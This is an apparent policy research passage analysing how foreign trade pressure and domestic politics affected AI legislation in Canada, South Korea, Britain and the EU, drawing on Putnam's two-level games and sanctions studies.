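ITIF calls the Brussels Effect "regulatory imperialism" and argues that copying European rules harms poorer countries. In its view, the EU writes the rules with its own economy in mind, and countries that had no say in them must find the regulators, lawyers and technical staff to apply them. Local firms, it says, spend money on compliance that large Western competitors can afford more easily. ITIF also argues that Kenya borrowed heavily from the GDPR even though the African Union already had its own data protection convention.

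The concern about staff and money is well founded, as Indonesia's missing authority shows. ITIF's economic figures are much weaker. It cites a study that found tighter restrictions on data reduced South Africa's gross output by 9.1% and Indonesia's by 7.8% between 2013 and 2018. Those losses cannot be the cost of copying the GDPR, which took effect only in 2018, four years before Indonesia passed its own law.

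Defenders of copying can reply that a legislature that borrows a text is free to change it, as Brazil's Senate did. Borrowing also saves drafting work. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that firms selling in both the EU and the copying country then face fewer conflicting requirements. And exporters must follow the EU's rules in Europe even if their own country doesn't copy them.

The strength of the objection depends on who has to comply. Rules on high-risk uses fall on the hospital that buys a diagnostic system or the local startup that sells hiring software, so they could be expensive for a poor country. Duties on frontier models fall on a handful of very rich companies, nearly all of them foreign. The Brazilian consul-general made this point about local startups. A small country has little power to enforce frontier duties, because a developer could withhold a model there and lose little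 revenue.

### Copied categories and frontier duties

Peru and Vietnam mainly copied the EU's method of classifying AI systems by use, and Canada considered doing the same. Under this method, a system that screens job applicants is high-risk because of what it does, however small its underlying model. Frontier duties instead apply to the model itself, before anyone knows how customers will use it. Brazil's Senate text includes some duties for general-purpose systems that pose systemic risk, but it defines that risk chiefly by the effect on fundamental rights rather than the prospect of mass casualties.

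Timing explains part of the difference, because the early copiers were working from an EU draft that had no frontier duties. Canada's government introduced its bill in June 2022, Brazil's bill followed in May 2023, and Peru passed its first AI law that July. EU negotiators did not agree on the rules for the most capable models until December 2023, and the Code of Practice that explains them appeared in July 2025.

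A lack of expertise better explains why, apart from Norway, no country outside the EU is adopting the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models unchanged. Almada suggests that many countries lack the technical and legal staff to implement these rules even if they want to. Legislators can also draw on other laws. New York and Illinois based their frontier laws on California's approach, not the EU's.

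The de facto route may also make the de jure one less necessary. If a developer tests a model thoroughly once because the EU requires it, people in Brazil get a safer model without any Brazilian law. Siegmann and Anderljung expected firms' compliance to have the opposite effect, encouraging other countries to legislate because the extra burden would be small. Both effects are possible, but a government that relies on European testing gives up some things that only its own law could secure. For example, a developer must report a serious incident to European regulators but not to Brazil's.

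## Trade threats, and how governments respond to them

A tariff hurts exporters, but ministers and legislators would have to change the law that provoked it. A trade threat therefore works only if the harm to exporters also causes problems for those politicians.

### Two negotiations at once

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, compared international bargaining to a game that a government plays at two levels, with foreign governments at one and its own legislature, ministries, parties, firms and unions at the other. An agreement has to be acceptable at both levels, and Putnam called the set of agreements that could pass at home the "win-set". He repeated a remark attributed to John Dunlop, a former US labour secretary, that negotiations between two sides usually need three agreements, one across the table and one on each side of it.

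Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to adopt extra stimulus worth 1% of national income, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and the United States promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Unusually, the governments kept nearly all their promises.

In each country, a group inside the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but could not win the argument at home. Some German officials favoured a stimulus before the 1980 elections, but the finance ministry and the leaders of the central bank opposed it. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately agreed with the officials who wanted it and let other governments appear to push him into it. American negotiators occasionally asked their foreign counterparts to put more pressure on Washington over oil imports.

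Putnam concluded that the policies would probably not have changed without foreign pressure, and that foreign pressure would not have been enough without allies at home. He admitted that the first claim is hard to establish. The Japanese officials involved disagreed about how much foreign pressure mattered. One in the finance ministry credited it with 70% of the decision, while one in the trade ministry guessed half.

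For AI laws, this suggests that threats will work best where a strong domestic group already dislikes the law. In those cases, it will also be hardest to tell whether the threat caused the change, because the domestic group could have caused it by itself.

### When giving way is cheaper

In its simplest form, the condition for yielding is:

**probability of the penalty × cost of the penalty > political cost of giving way**

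Suppose a country's frontier AI law requires outside audits, and a foreign government threatens a tariff that would cost the country €2 billion unless the country drops them. Ministers think there is a 40% chance that the threat is serious, so refusing has an expected cost of €0.8 billion. They would pay €1 billion to avoid the lost votes and party quarrel that would follow a retreat, so they refuse. The table shows how changing one condition affects the decision.

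| What is different | Expected cost of refusing | Political cost of giving way | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0.8bn | €1.0bn | Refuse |
| Local exporters start campaigning against the audits | €0.8bn | €0.6bn | Give way |
| The foreign government asks only for a year's delay | €0.8bn | €0.3bn | Give way |
| The penalty would cost €3bn | €1.2bn | €1.0bn | Give way |
| Ministers put the chance of a penalty at 10% | €0.2bn | €1.0bn | Refuse |

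The second row is Putnam's mechanism. The third row is a reason to expect that outsiders will more often win delays than repeals.

The formula assumes that dropping the audits removes the threat. If ministers expect a 20% chance of the tariff even after they drop the audits, doing so lowers the risk only from 40% to 20%, which is worth €0.4 billion. The exporters' campaign would then not be enough to change the decision.

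Ministers also need votes. Suppose that in a parliament of 100 members, 40 already want to drop the audits, 45 want to keep them, and 15 care mainly about jobs in exporting industries. If the threat persuades those 15 to support repeal, the repeal passes with 55 votes. If only 30 members had wanted repeal and 55 had opposed it, the repeal would have failed with 45 votes, despite the same threat.

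### How often economic pressure succeeds

The best-known estimate of how often sanctions succeed comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, they judged 40 of 115 uses of sanctions since 1914 successful, or about 34%. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed those 40 cases and accepted only five as successes. He argued that force or the threat of it had decided the outcome in 18 cases. In eight, he found no evidence that the target had made the demanded concession. He did not count six as economic sanctions, and he considered three too unclear to judge. By his count, sanctions succeeded in about 4% of the 115 cases.

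Much of the disagreement is over what counts as success. Hufbauer and his colleagues scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target's policy changed and on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. They counted a product of 9 or more as a success, so sanctions could succeed alongside military pressure. Pape wanted to know what sanctions achieve without military pressure, and continued the argument in his 1998 reply to Elliott, *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) expanded the collection to 174 case studies and again found a success rate of about a third, rising to about half where the demand was modest.

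Pape deliberately left out trade disputes. He classed a threat against China over human rights as a sanction, but a threat over copyright infringement as part of a trade war, because its aim is better terms for the country making the threat. He did not dispute that economic pressure can be useful in trade disputes. Drezner's Section 301 cases, which had a much higher rate of concessions, are trade disputes.

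The distinction matters for frontier AI because it separates pressure to loosen a law from pressure to tighten one. A government that objects to another country's audit rule because the rule burdens its own firms is in a trade dispute. If it instead wants that country to start regulating dangerous models, it is asking for a change that brings it no commercial gain, and Pape found few successes for demands of that kind. His 4% success rate is probably too low even for these demands, since many of the sanctions he studied were meant to end wars or bring down governments, and passing a law is a smaller request.

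The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* also argues that allies yield more readily than other countries because they expect less future conflict, so a concession is less likely to be used against them later. Its examples include American financial pressure on Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956 and on allies considering nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Most governments that have faced American complaints about digital laws since 2025 are also allies. Scholars disagree about whether a penalty's effect depends more on its total cost or, as some cited by Bapat et al. contend, on who bears it. Putnam's account supports the second view, because a small loss to a firm with friends in the cabinet can move a government more than a large loss spread across the population.

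### Conditions for joining the EU

The EU has probably changed more foreign laws than anyone else in recent decades, mainly by withholding membership until countries meet its conditions. In 1993 it told the former communist countries of central and eastern Europe that to join they must have stable democratic institutions, protect minorities, run a working market economy and be able to apply the whole body of EU law.

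The political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier explained the results in 2004 with a condition much like the one above: a government adopts the EU's rules if the reward outweighs the domestic disadvantages of adopting them. Latvia and Slovakia show both outcomes. In December 1997 the EU left both out of the first group of countries it invited to negotiate. European officials had asked Latvia for specific amendments to a law that made it hard for many Russian-speaking residents to become citizens. Parliament passed the amendments in June 1998, opponents forced a referendum, and about 53% of voters chose to keep them. In Slovakia the government of Vladimír Mečiar refused to meet the EU's conditions because doing so would have weakened its hold on power. Voters removed it in 1998, and the next government passed a law on minority languages in July 1999. The EU invited both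 countries to negotiate that December.

Latvia's amendments closely matched what outsiders had demanded, and the narrow referendum suggests that many citizens would not have chosen them without that pressure. In Slovakia, the EU's conditions had no effect until the government changed. Judith Kelley's 2004 study of minority laws in four countries in the region similarly found that persuasion alone rarely overcame strong domestic opposition, but making membership conditional on a change usually did.

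No other body can offer a reward for an AI law as large as EU membership. Countries that join the EU in future will have to apply the AI Act, but none of the candidates is home to a leading AI developer.

### American pressure on whaling

Whaling is a rare case in which one government used trade penalties to make others adopt stricter rules to protect a shared resource. The Pelly Amendment, an American law of 1971, lets the president ban fish imports from a country whose citizens undermine an international conservation agreement. A 1979 law requires the government to cut such a country's fishing quota in American waters by at least half.

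These laws worked well at first. In 1978 the United States formally declared that Chile, Peru and South Korea were weakening the International Whaling Commission's rules by whaling outside it. All three joined the commission within about a year. In 1982 the commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, and Japan filed an objection that exempted it. In 1984 Japan agreed to withdraw the objection, on the understanding that the United States would not cut Japan's fishing quota. Fishing off Alaska was worth far more to Japan than whaling, so the Japanese companies with boats there had a strong reason to want a settlement.

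The concession did not last in practice. Japan stopped commercial whaling by 1988 but began "research" whaling in 1987. The United States took away Japan's fishing quota in American waters in 1988, but American boats had already replaced most foreign ones there, so the penalty cost Japan little. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. The US government declared that Norway was undermining the commission, but President Clinton did not restrict its exports. No president had banned a whaling country's fish before, so Norway had little reason to expect a ban. In the formula, the cost of the penalty had fallen for Japan and its probability had fallen for Norway. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

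### The EU's charge on aviation emissions

The EU has also faced trade threats. From 1 January 2012 it required airlines to hold permits for the carbon dioxide emitted on every flight to or from its airports. The requirement covered the whole journey, so a flight from San Francisco to London needed permits for emissions over California. US airlines challenged the requirement in court, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in December 2011.

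Foreign governments objected strongly. In October 2011 the US House of Representatives passed a bill allowing the transport secretary to forbid American airlines to take part. In February 2012 China told its airlines not to join without government approval, and officials from more than twenty countries met in Moscow to discuss retaliation. The next month the parent company of Airbus, the European aircraft maker, said China was holding up orders for dozens of its long-haul jets. Airbus and several large European airlines then wrote to the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Spain to warn them of the cost.

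On 12 November 2012 the European Commission proposed suspending the charge for flights between Europe and other continents. No airline had yet had to hand over permits for 2012, because the first deadline was the following April. Although the American bill has 2011 in its title, President Obama signed it only on 27 November 2012, fifteen days after the Commission's proposal. The threat of the law could therefore have influenced the EU's decision, but its enactment came too late to do so.

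Judging by the four questions set out earlier, foreign pressure seems fairly clearly to have been the main cause here. Foreign governments had demanded that the EU stop charging their airlines for long-haul flights, and the EU suspended the charge on those flights. Airbus and some European airlines also wanted relief, but Airbus was worried about its Chinese orders, so its lobbying was partly an effect of the foreign threat. The charge still applied to flights within Europe, where European airlines do most of the business, which would be odd if local industry had been the main cause. Without the protests, the charge would probably have gone ahead, since the court had just approved it and the EU's legislators had not asked for a change.

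Another reason the Commission gave was that the UN's aviation agency had agreed three days earlier to work on a worldwide scheme. This reason was at least partly genuine, because the EU had wanted a worldwide scheme all along. Its charge had put pressure on other countries to negotiate, just as their threats had put pressure on the EU. In 2016 the agency adopted a scheme under which airlines offset some of the growth in their emissions. The EU first described its suspension as a one-year pause but has extended it several times, including a 2023 extension until the end of 2026.

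### Canada's digital services tax

Canada's retreat in 2025 was faster and matched the demand even more closely. Its digital services tax, enacted in June 2024, took 3% of what large technology companies earned from Canadian users through advertising, online marketplaces and similar services. It applied to revenue from 2022 onwards, so the first bill, due on 30 June 2025, covered several years. Most of the companies that owed the tax were American.

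On Friday 27 June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of its digital services tax and said he would announce a new tariff within a week. On Sunday evening, the day before payment was due, the Canadian government said it would stop collecting the tax and repeal it. Talks resumed, and the government put the repeal into a budget bill that November.

Trump's demand was specific and recent, and Canada conceded exactly what he had asked for. Canadian business groups had opposed the tax for years, so he had domestic allies of the sort that Putnam describes, but the government had passed it over their objections. The Biden administration had also opposed the tax and started a formal trade dispute in August 2024, without success. It is unusually clear that the tax would otherwise have gone ahead, because the finance minister had said so earlier that June.

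Canada yielded quickly because it risked losing far more in trade than its digital services tax would raise. Its budget watchdog expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports, worth more than C$500 billion a year, went to the United States, so losing just 1% of them would have meant over C$5 billion in lost sales. Lost sales are not the same as lost income, but the gap is wide enough that the decision looks easy.

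Canada gained less than it might have hoped from giving way on its digital services tax. On 1 August 2025 Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods that fall outside the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%, and in October he broke off talks again, this time over a television advertisement. Britain has had a 2% digital services tax since 2020 and kept it when it made a trade deal with the United States in May 2025, so a country could reach an agreement with Washington without giving up such a tax.

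### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea is the closest thing to a test of trade pressure on a frontier AI law outside the EU. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the responsible ministry had to write the detailed rules during 2025, while the Trump administration complained about Korean digital policy throughout the year.

Korean companies had been asking for more time since at least early 2025, and at least one legislator proposed delaying the law until January 2029, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Seungmin Lee, 2026). Firms complained that the category of "high-impact" AI, which covers systems that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, was too vague, and that small companies had to meet the same requirements as large ones. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI startups, 98% said they did not feel ready to comply.

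South Korean President Lee Jae-myung met Trump in Washington on 25 August 2025. Trump then threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries that discriminate against American technology companies. Fox Business' *New South Korea law seen shielding China, targeting US tech* describes a planned Online Platform Act as the background to the threat. Critics said the act would burden Google, Apple and other American firms while sparing Chinese ones. The State Department told Fox Business that it had talked with Seoul about the burden on American digital companies for several years, and again that week. The department did not single out the AI Basic Act.

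Two weeks later, on 8 September, the Korean science ministry published its draft rules. Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions* that the ministry refused calls to suspend the law's duties and instead offered a grace period on fines. Yoo adds that the refusal left open the possibility of trade tension with the United States. In November the ministry said the grace period would last at least a year.

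The grace period was a larger concession than it sounds. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion article by the Korean privacy lawyer Min, reports that official documents said it should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The fines were small anyway, with a maximum of 30 million won (about $21,000) according to the law firm Cooley. That is a serious sum for a startup with ten employees but negligible for OpenAI or Google, so American companies had much less to gain from the grace period than Korean ones.

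American demands during this period were mostly about issues other than South Korea's AI law. In mid-November 2025 the two governments published a summary of their trade agreement, which did not name the law. In it, South Korea promised not to discriminate against American firms in its rules on online platforms and telecoms network fees. USTR, the office of the US trade representative, also sends the president and Congress a yearly report on foreign trade barriers. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), an American industry group, describes this report as a way for companies to make their complaints known to the government. The 2026 edition, published in March, criticised Korea's platform bill, its limits on exporting location data and its network fees, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Points to Platform Law as Korea's Trade Barrier* (2026). Its new complaint about AI concerned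 how the Korean government buys AI infrastructure, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Q1 2026 U.S.-Korea Trade, Investment, and Diplomacy Ledger* (2026). South Korea's trade ministry replied that it would keep consulting Washington, as Jenny Lee (2026) reported in *South Korea signals continued engagement after US flags data, platform concerns*.

The US government tends to object publicly to Korean laws it dislikes. In July 2026 it expressed "significant concerns" about a revised law on false information online, as Park (2026) reported in *US State Department expresses 'significant concerns' over Korea's 'fake news' law*. It made no similar public statement about the AI Basic Act, which is some evidence that the law was not a priority, although officials could have raised it privately.

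Korea's answers to the four questions differ from Canada's on almost every point. No public American demand included a grace period on fines. Korea paused enforcement but kept the duty that applies only to foreign companies, appointing a local representative, though the pause also covers fines for breaching it. Korean industry badly wanted the delay and had asked for it before the August summit. On whether the delay would have happened anyway, Seungmin Lee attributes the grace period to the industry's requests and to the EU's own delays in applying its AI Act. The EU's example may therefore have influenced the law, and the general threat of tariffs may have made ministers keener to avoid another dispute, but domestic lobbying is enough to explain the grace period.

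Later events fit this account. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that an amendment effective from 21 July 2026 asks public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy and adds help for people who struggle to use AI. Korean industry was still complaining about the criteria for high-impact AI. 심 (2026) reported in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* that Amazon's cloud business has praised the law, whose first year has emphasised guidance over punishment, as an example for other countries. American firms seem content with the result, but that doesn't show that they caused it.

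### Britain's missing AI bill

In Britain the question is why a promised bill never appeared. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would look for "the most appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, as quoted in Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech*. The bill would have required companies to give their models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. In December 2024 the government was still working on it. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) urged ministers to act quickly, because few other countries had regulated frontier AI and a British law could influence developers and governments abroad.

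In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers were delaying the UK's AI bill to align with the Trump administration. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* notes that the sources were anonymous Labour figures. Computing likewise attributes the repeated delays to fear of an American backlash. Labour insiders would know about such a decision, but those who wanted the bill had a motive to present the delay as giving in to Trump. The bill was also already late when Trump took office. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) says that observers had expected it by the end of 2024, though Trump had won the election by then.

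More domestic reasons for delay emerged later. In June 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers were postponing the AI bill again to write a broader one that would also cover copyright, over which the government had just fought a long battle with the House of Lords. The government's programme for the parliamentary session that opened in May 2026 had no AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026). It instead included a bill that would let firms test new products, including AI, under temporarily relaxed rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

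Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and his government has given several reasons for not legislating. At the Labour Party's 2026 conference the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the infrastructure to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to train a leading language model there. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) said Narayan was overstating the law. In late November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that common international principles should come before national legislation. He hopes to agree them at the G20 summit Britain will host in November 2027, and there is no timetable for a British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

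On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain might legislate and then find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). In Corbett's account of the interview, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026), he said the matter was "not as easy" as passing a law. He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, which was the core of the 2024 plan. Officials also worry that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator.

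This resembles coercion, but there is no public record of an American official or company telling Britain to drop the bill or lose access to models. Vice-President Vance attacked excessive regulation in February 2025, but only in general terms. The American export directive of June 2026 showed that access can end suddenly, and in August the vice-chairman of South Korea's national AI council warned that such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). If British ministers are giving way to a penalty they only imagine, campaigners will find that harder to fight than an explicit demand.

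The fear that companies will withdraw may also be larger than the risk. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain has no frontier AI law and the EU has the longest-standing one, along with many other digital rules, yet the difference is four percentage points. Developers might be more willing to skip Britain than the much larger EU market, and the 7% shows that access already depends on more than frontier AI legislation. But these figures don't suggest that companies will abandon a rich country because it requires safety tests.

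Parliament, by contrast, is pressing for tighter rules. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks, including the lack of any legal power to inspect models or halt their release, and calls for legislation to close them. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, says that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

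On the four questions, the British case is weaker than Canada's but more suggestive than South Korea's. Nobody outside Britain made a specific, dated demand, at least in public. The change was that the government did not introduce its promised bill. Ministers had their own reasons to delay, since they put growth first and did not want another fight over copyright. Even without American pressure, the bill would probably have appeared late, and possibly not at all. But ministers now name dependence on American models as a reason for not legislating. Because this admits weakness, it is more believable than most political excuses, though it is also convenient for a government that doesn't want a law.

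Elsewhere, the same government has risked losing access to American models. In October it added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refuse. Smith, who opposes the clause, writes that it could apply where an energy company or data centre relies on a developer's model. Burnham acknowledges that the bill does not deal fully with the wider problems of AI. If fear of losing American models were decisive, the government would probably not have asked for these powers over the companies that make them.

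## US pressure on the EU AI Act, 2025 to 2026

The AI Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as hiring software. It barely changed the duties on general-purpose models, although American diplomats had made their most specific objections to those.

### The fight over the Code of Practice

Vice-President Vance opened the campaign at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. He said that reports of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies troubled the administration, and that "America cannot and will not accept that". He named two European laws, the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content, and the GDPR.

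At the same summit, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen defended the AI Act but promised to "cut red tape". She was not giving way to Vance, as the Commission had published a plan to simplify EU law about two weeks earlier. Its list of bills to withdraw, dated the day of his speech, already included a proposed directive on compensation for harm caused by AI.

American companies focused more narrowly on the Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 participants had been drafting it in four working groups since September 2024, according to Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, told a Brussels event that the draft was "unworkable and infeasible" and that Meta would make sure the Trump administration understood its experience. On 12 March several lobby groups, including CCIA and the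 US Chamber of Commerce, urged the administration to "assertively engage foreign governments" over AI policies that could weaken American leadership, according to Agence Europe's *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations*. A few weeks later the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the Code. This sequence suggests that the government was at least partly passing on the companies' requests.

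The letter is not public, and accounts of it differ. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, a Bloomberg story of April 2025 by Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, reports that the letter opposed adopting the Code "in its current form", called the Code excessively burdensome, and offered the help of American experts. The letter also went to several European governments. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* says that the Mission wanted the Code withdrawn. PYMNTS, a business news site that cites Bloomberg, says the letter also asked for a pause in phasing in the whole AI Act until the EU had dealt with Washington's objections, but the Bloomberg story does not mention this request.

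The difference affects how to judge the result, because the EU could revise a draft far more easily than it could suspend a law. MLex's *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful* reports that a leading AI scientist advised the drafters to treat the letter as suggestions for improvement, which suggests that it contained more than a demand to scrap the text.

The Commission acknowledged the letter and said it would go ahead. Publication of the final Code slipped from 2 May to 10 July 2025. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* describes the delay against a background of intense company lobbying and American criticism. The delay did not change the law itself. On 1 August, the Commission and the member states accepted the Code as an adequate way to comply, and the duties on general-purpose models began the next day, as scheduled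 in the AI Act.

Despite the US government's hostility, most of the leading American developers signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Kroet (2025) reports in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* that an EU official had said in May that American companies did not seem to have changed their attitude to the Code since Trump took office.

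The code of practice became softer as it was redrafted. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent in March to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, legislators who had negotiated the AI Act protested that assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". Fortune (2025) reported that they feared the EU was bending to American companies and the Trump administration. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google later said the final version was closer than the first to what it thought Europe's economy needed.

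The legislators protested the change in March, and Bloomberg dated Washington's letter to the weeks before 26 April, so the letter probably did not cause the change. Company lobbying is the better explanation. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, concluded that large technology companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the text. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission also gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

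The loosening also mattered less for catastrophic risks than for rights. Under the final Code, developers of the most capable models must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must consider damage to fundamental rights when deciding whether to assess other risks.

### The trade deal of summer 2025

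Trump and von der Leyen agreed on a trade deal in Scotland on 27 July 2025 that capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. In a joint statement on 21 August, both sides committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU's most specific digital promise was that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate. The statement did not mention the AI Act. Its main reference to AI was that the EU intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips.

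The statement could be explicit when the Americans wanted a particular law changed. For example, the EU promised to try to ensure that two laws on companies' environmental and social responsibilities did not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. The Commission maintained that it had not bargained away its right to regulate technology. The phrase "digital trade barriers" is vague enough to cover the AI Act, and there may have been private understandings, but no evidence of one about the Act has emerged.

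### The AI Omnibus

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, mainly to delay the duties on high-risk systems. Under the original plan, the duties would have applied to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other compliance tools were ready, and to AI built into regulated products twelve months after. The plan also included final deadlines in case the standards never came.

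*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a guide by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, attributes most of the later changes to the institutions that wanted them. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both rejected the flexible start and insisted on fixed dates. Each also proposed a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which the Commission had not suggested. Parliament kept a duty on companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, which the Commission had wanted to drop.

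The US kept up its pressure after the proposal. Five days later, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European ministers in Brussels that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs depended on changes to their digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, called this "blackmail". In December the US trade representative's office threatened to restrict European service companies, naming SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral among others. Both disputes were mainly about taxes, fines and platform rules.

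Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal early on 7 May 2026, after about nine hours of talks. Member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators had split the law from a larger digital package and rushed it through so that it would take effect before those duties did.

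The table compares the US government's demands with what happened. The new dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and the old ones from the original text of *Article 113, EU AI Act*.

| Part of the AI Act | US government demand | Result | Support for change inside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | A pause in phasing in the Act, according to PYMNTS | Duties moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 | Strong: companies, several governments, the Commission |
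| High-risk AI built into products such as lifts and toys | The same | Duties moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 | Strong |
| General-purpose models | The same | Duties began on 2 August 2025 and have not changed | Some: a group of 46 chief executives wanted a two-year delay |
| The Commission's power to investigate and fine model providers | The same | Began on 2 August 2026, as planned | Little |
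| Code of Practice | Withdraw it or rewrite it | Published in July 2025, ten weeks late, and still in use | Mixed: companies wanted it looser, legislators stricter |
| Sexual images made without consent | None reported | New ban from 2 December 2026 | Strong: Parliament and the Council |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), a note from an American law firm, confirms that the AI Omnibus does not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The computing threshold for the heaviest duties also stays. The only change to the chapter on these models removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by formal legal act and make it generally valid across the EU. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, so the change has little effect.

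Some changes gave the EU more power over frontier developers. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, along with AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, order companies to keep documents, and fine them. Companies may well prefer one regulator to 27 national ones, so this wasn't simply a defeat for the industry. But most of the firms affected are American, so the change is unlikely to have been meant to appease Washington.

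### Why the high-risk duties moved

The official explanation for the later dates is that the technical standards were late. Standards tell a company how to meet a legal duty, and the European standards bodies were originally due to deliver them by April 2025. The recitals of the AI Omnibus, in which legislators give their reasons, cite these delays and the slow creation of national authorities. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules* says the later dates will help ensure that standards are in place first.

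There is good reason to believe that late technical standards, and not just US pressure, led to the delay of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission's first proposal tied the delay to the standards, so the rules would have applied sooner if the standards had arrived sooner. If the Commission had only wanted to please Washington, it would have had no reason to include that condition. The rules for general-purpose models, which had a finished Code of Practice, began on time despite American objections and requests for a pause from European companies.

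Even with the standards late, the Commission could have issued its own technical specifications or started with light enforcement, as South Korea did. The long postponement was therefore a choice, and many Europeans had been asking for it.

In early July 2025 the heads of 46 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause in June. On 18 November, the day before the Commission's proposal, France and Germany jointly asked for a twelve-month delay to the high-risk rules. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) attributes the eventual deal to pressure from industry and member states. Details of the law fit that account. For example, it spares machinery makers from most of the AI Act's direct requirements, which benefits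 German machine builders far more than Silicon Valley companies, and it extends relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, lent the delay credibility. His September 2024 report on European competitiveness, written at the Commission's request, argued that the EU's technology rules were holding back innovation. A year later he said that the first AI rules had taken effect without major complications and that the Code of Practice had clarified matters, but that the high-risk stage "should be paused until we better understand the drawbacks". The Commission's AI Omnibus, proposed two months later, made the same distinction between the earlier rules and the high-risk rules.

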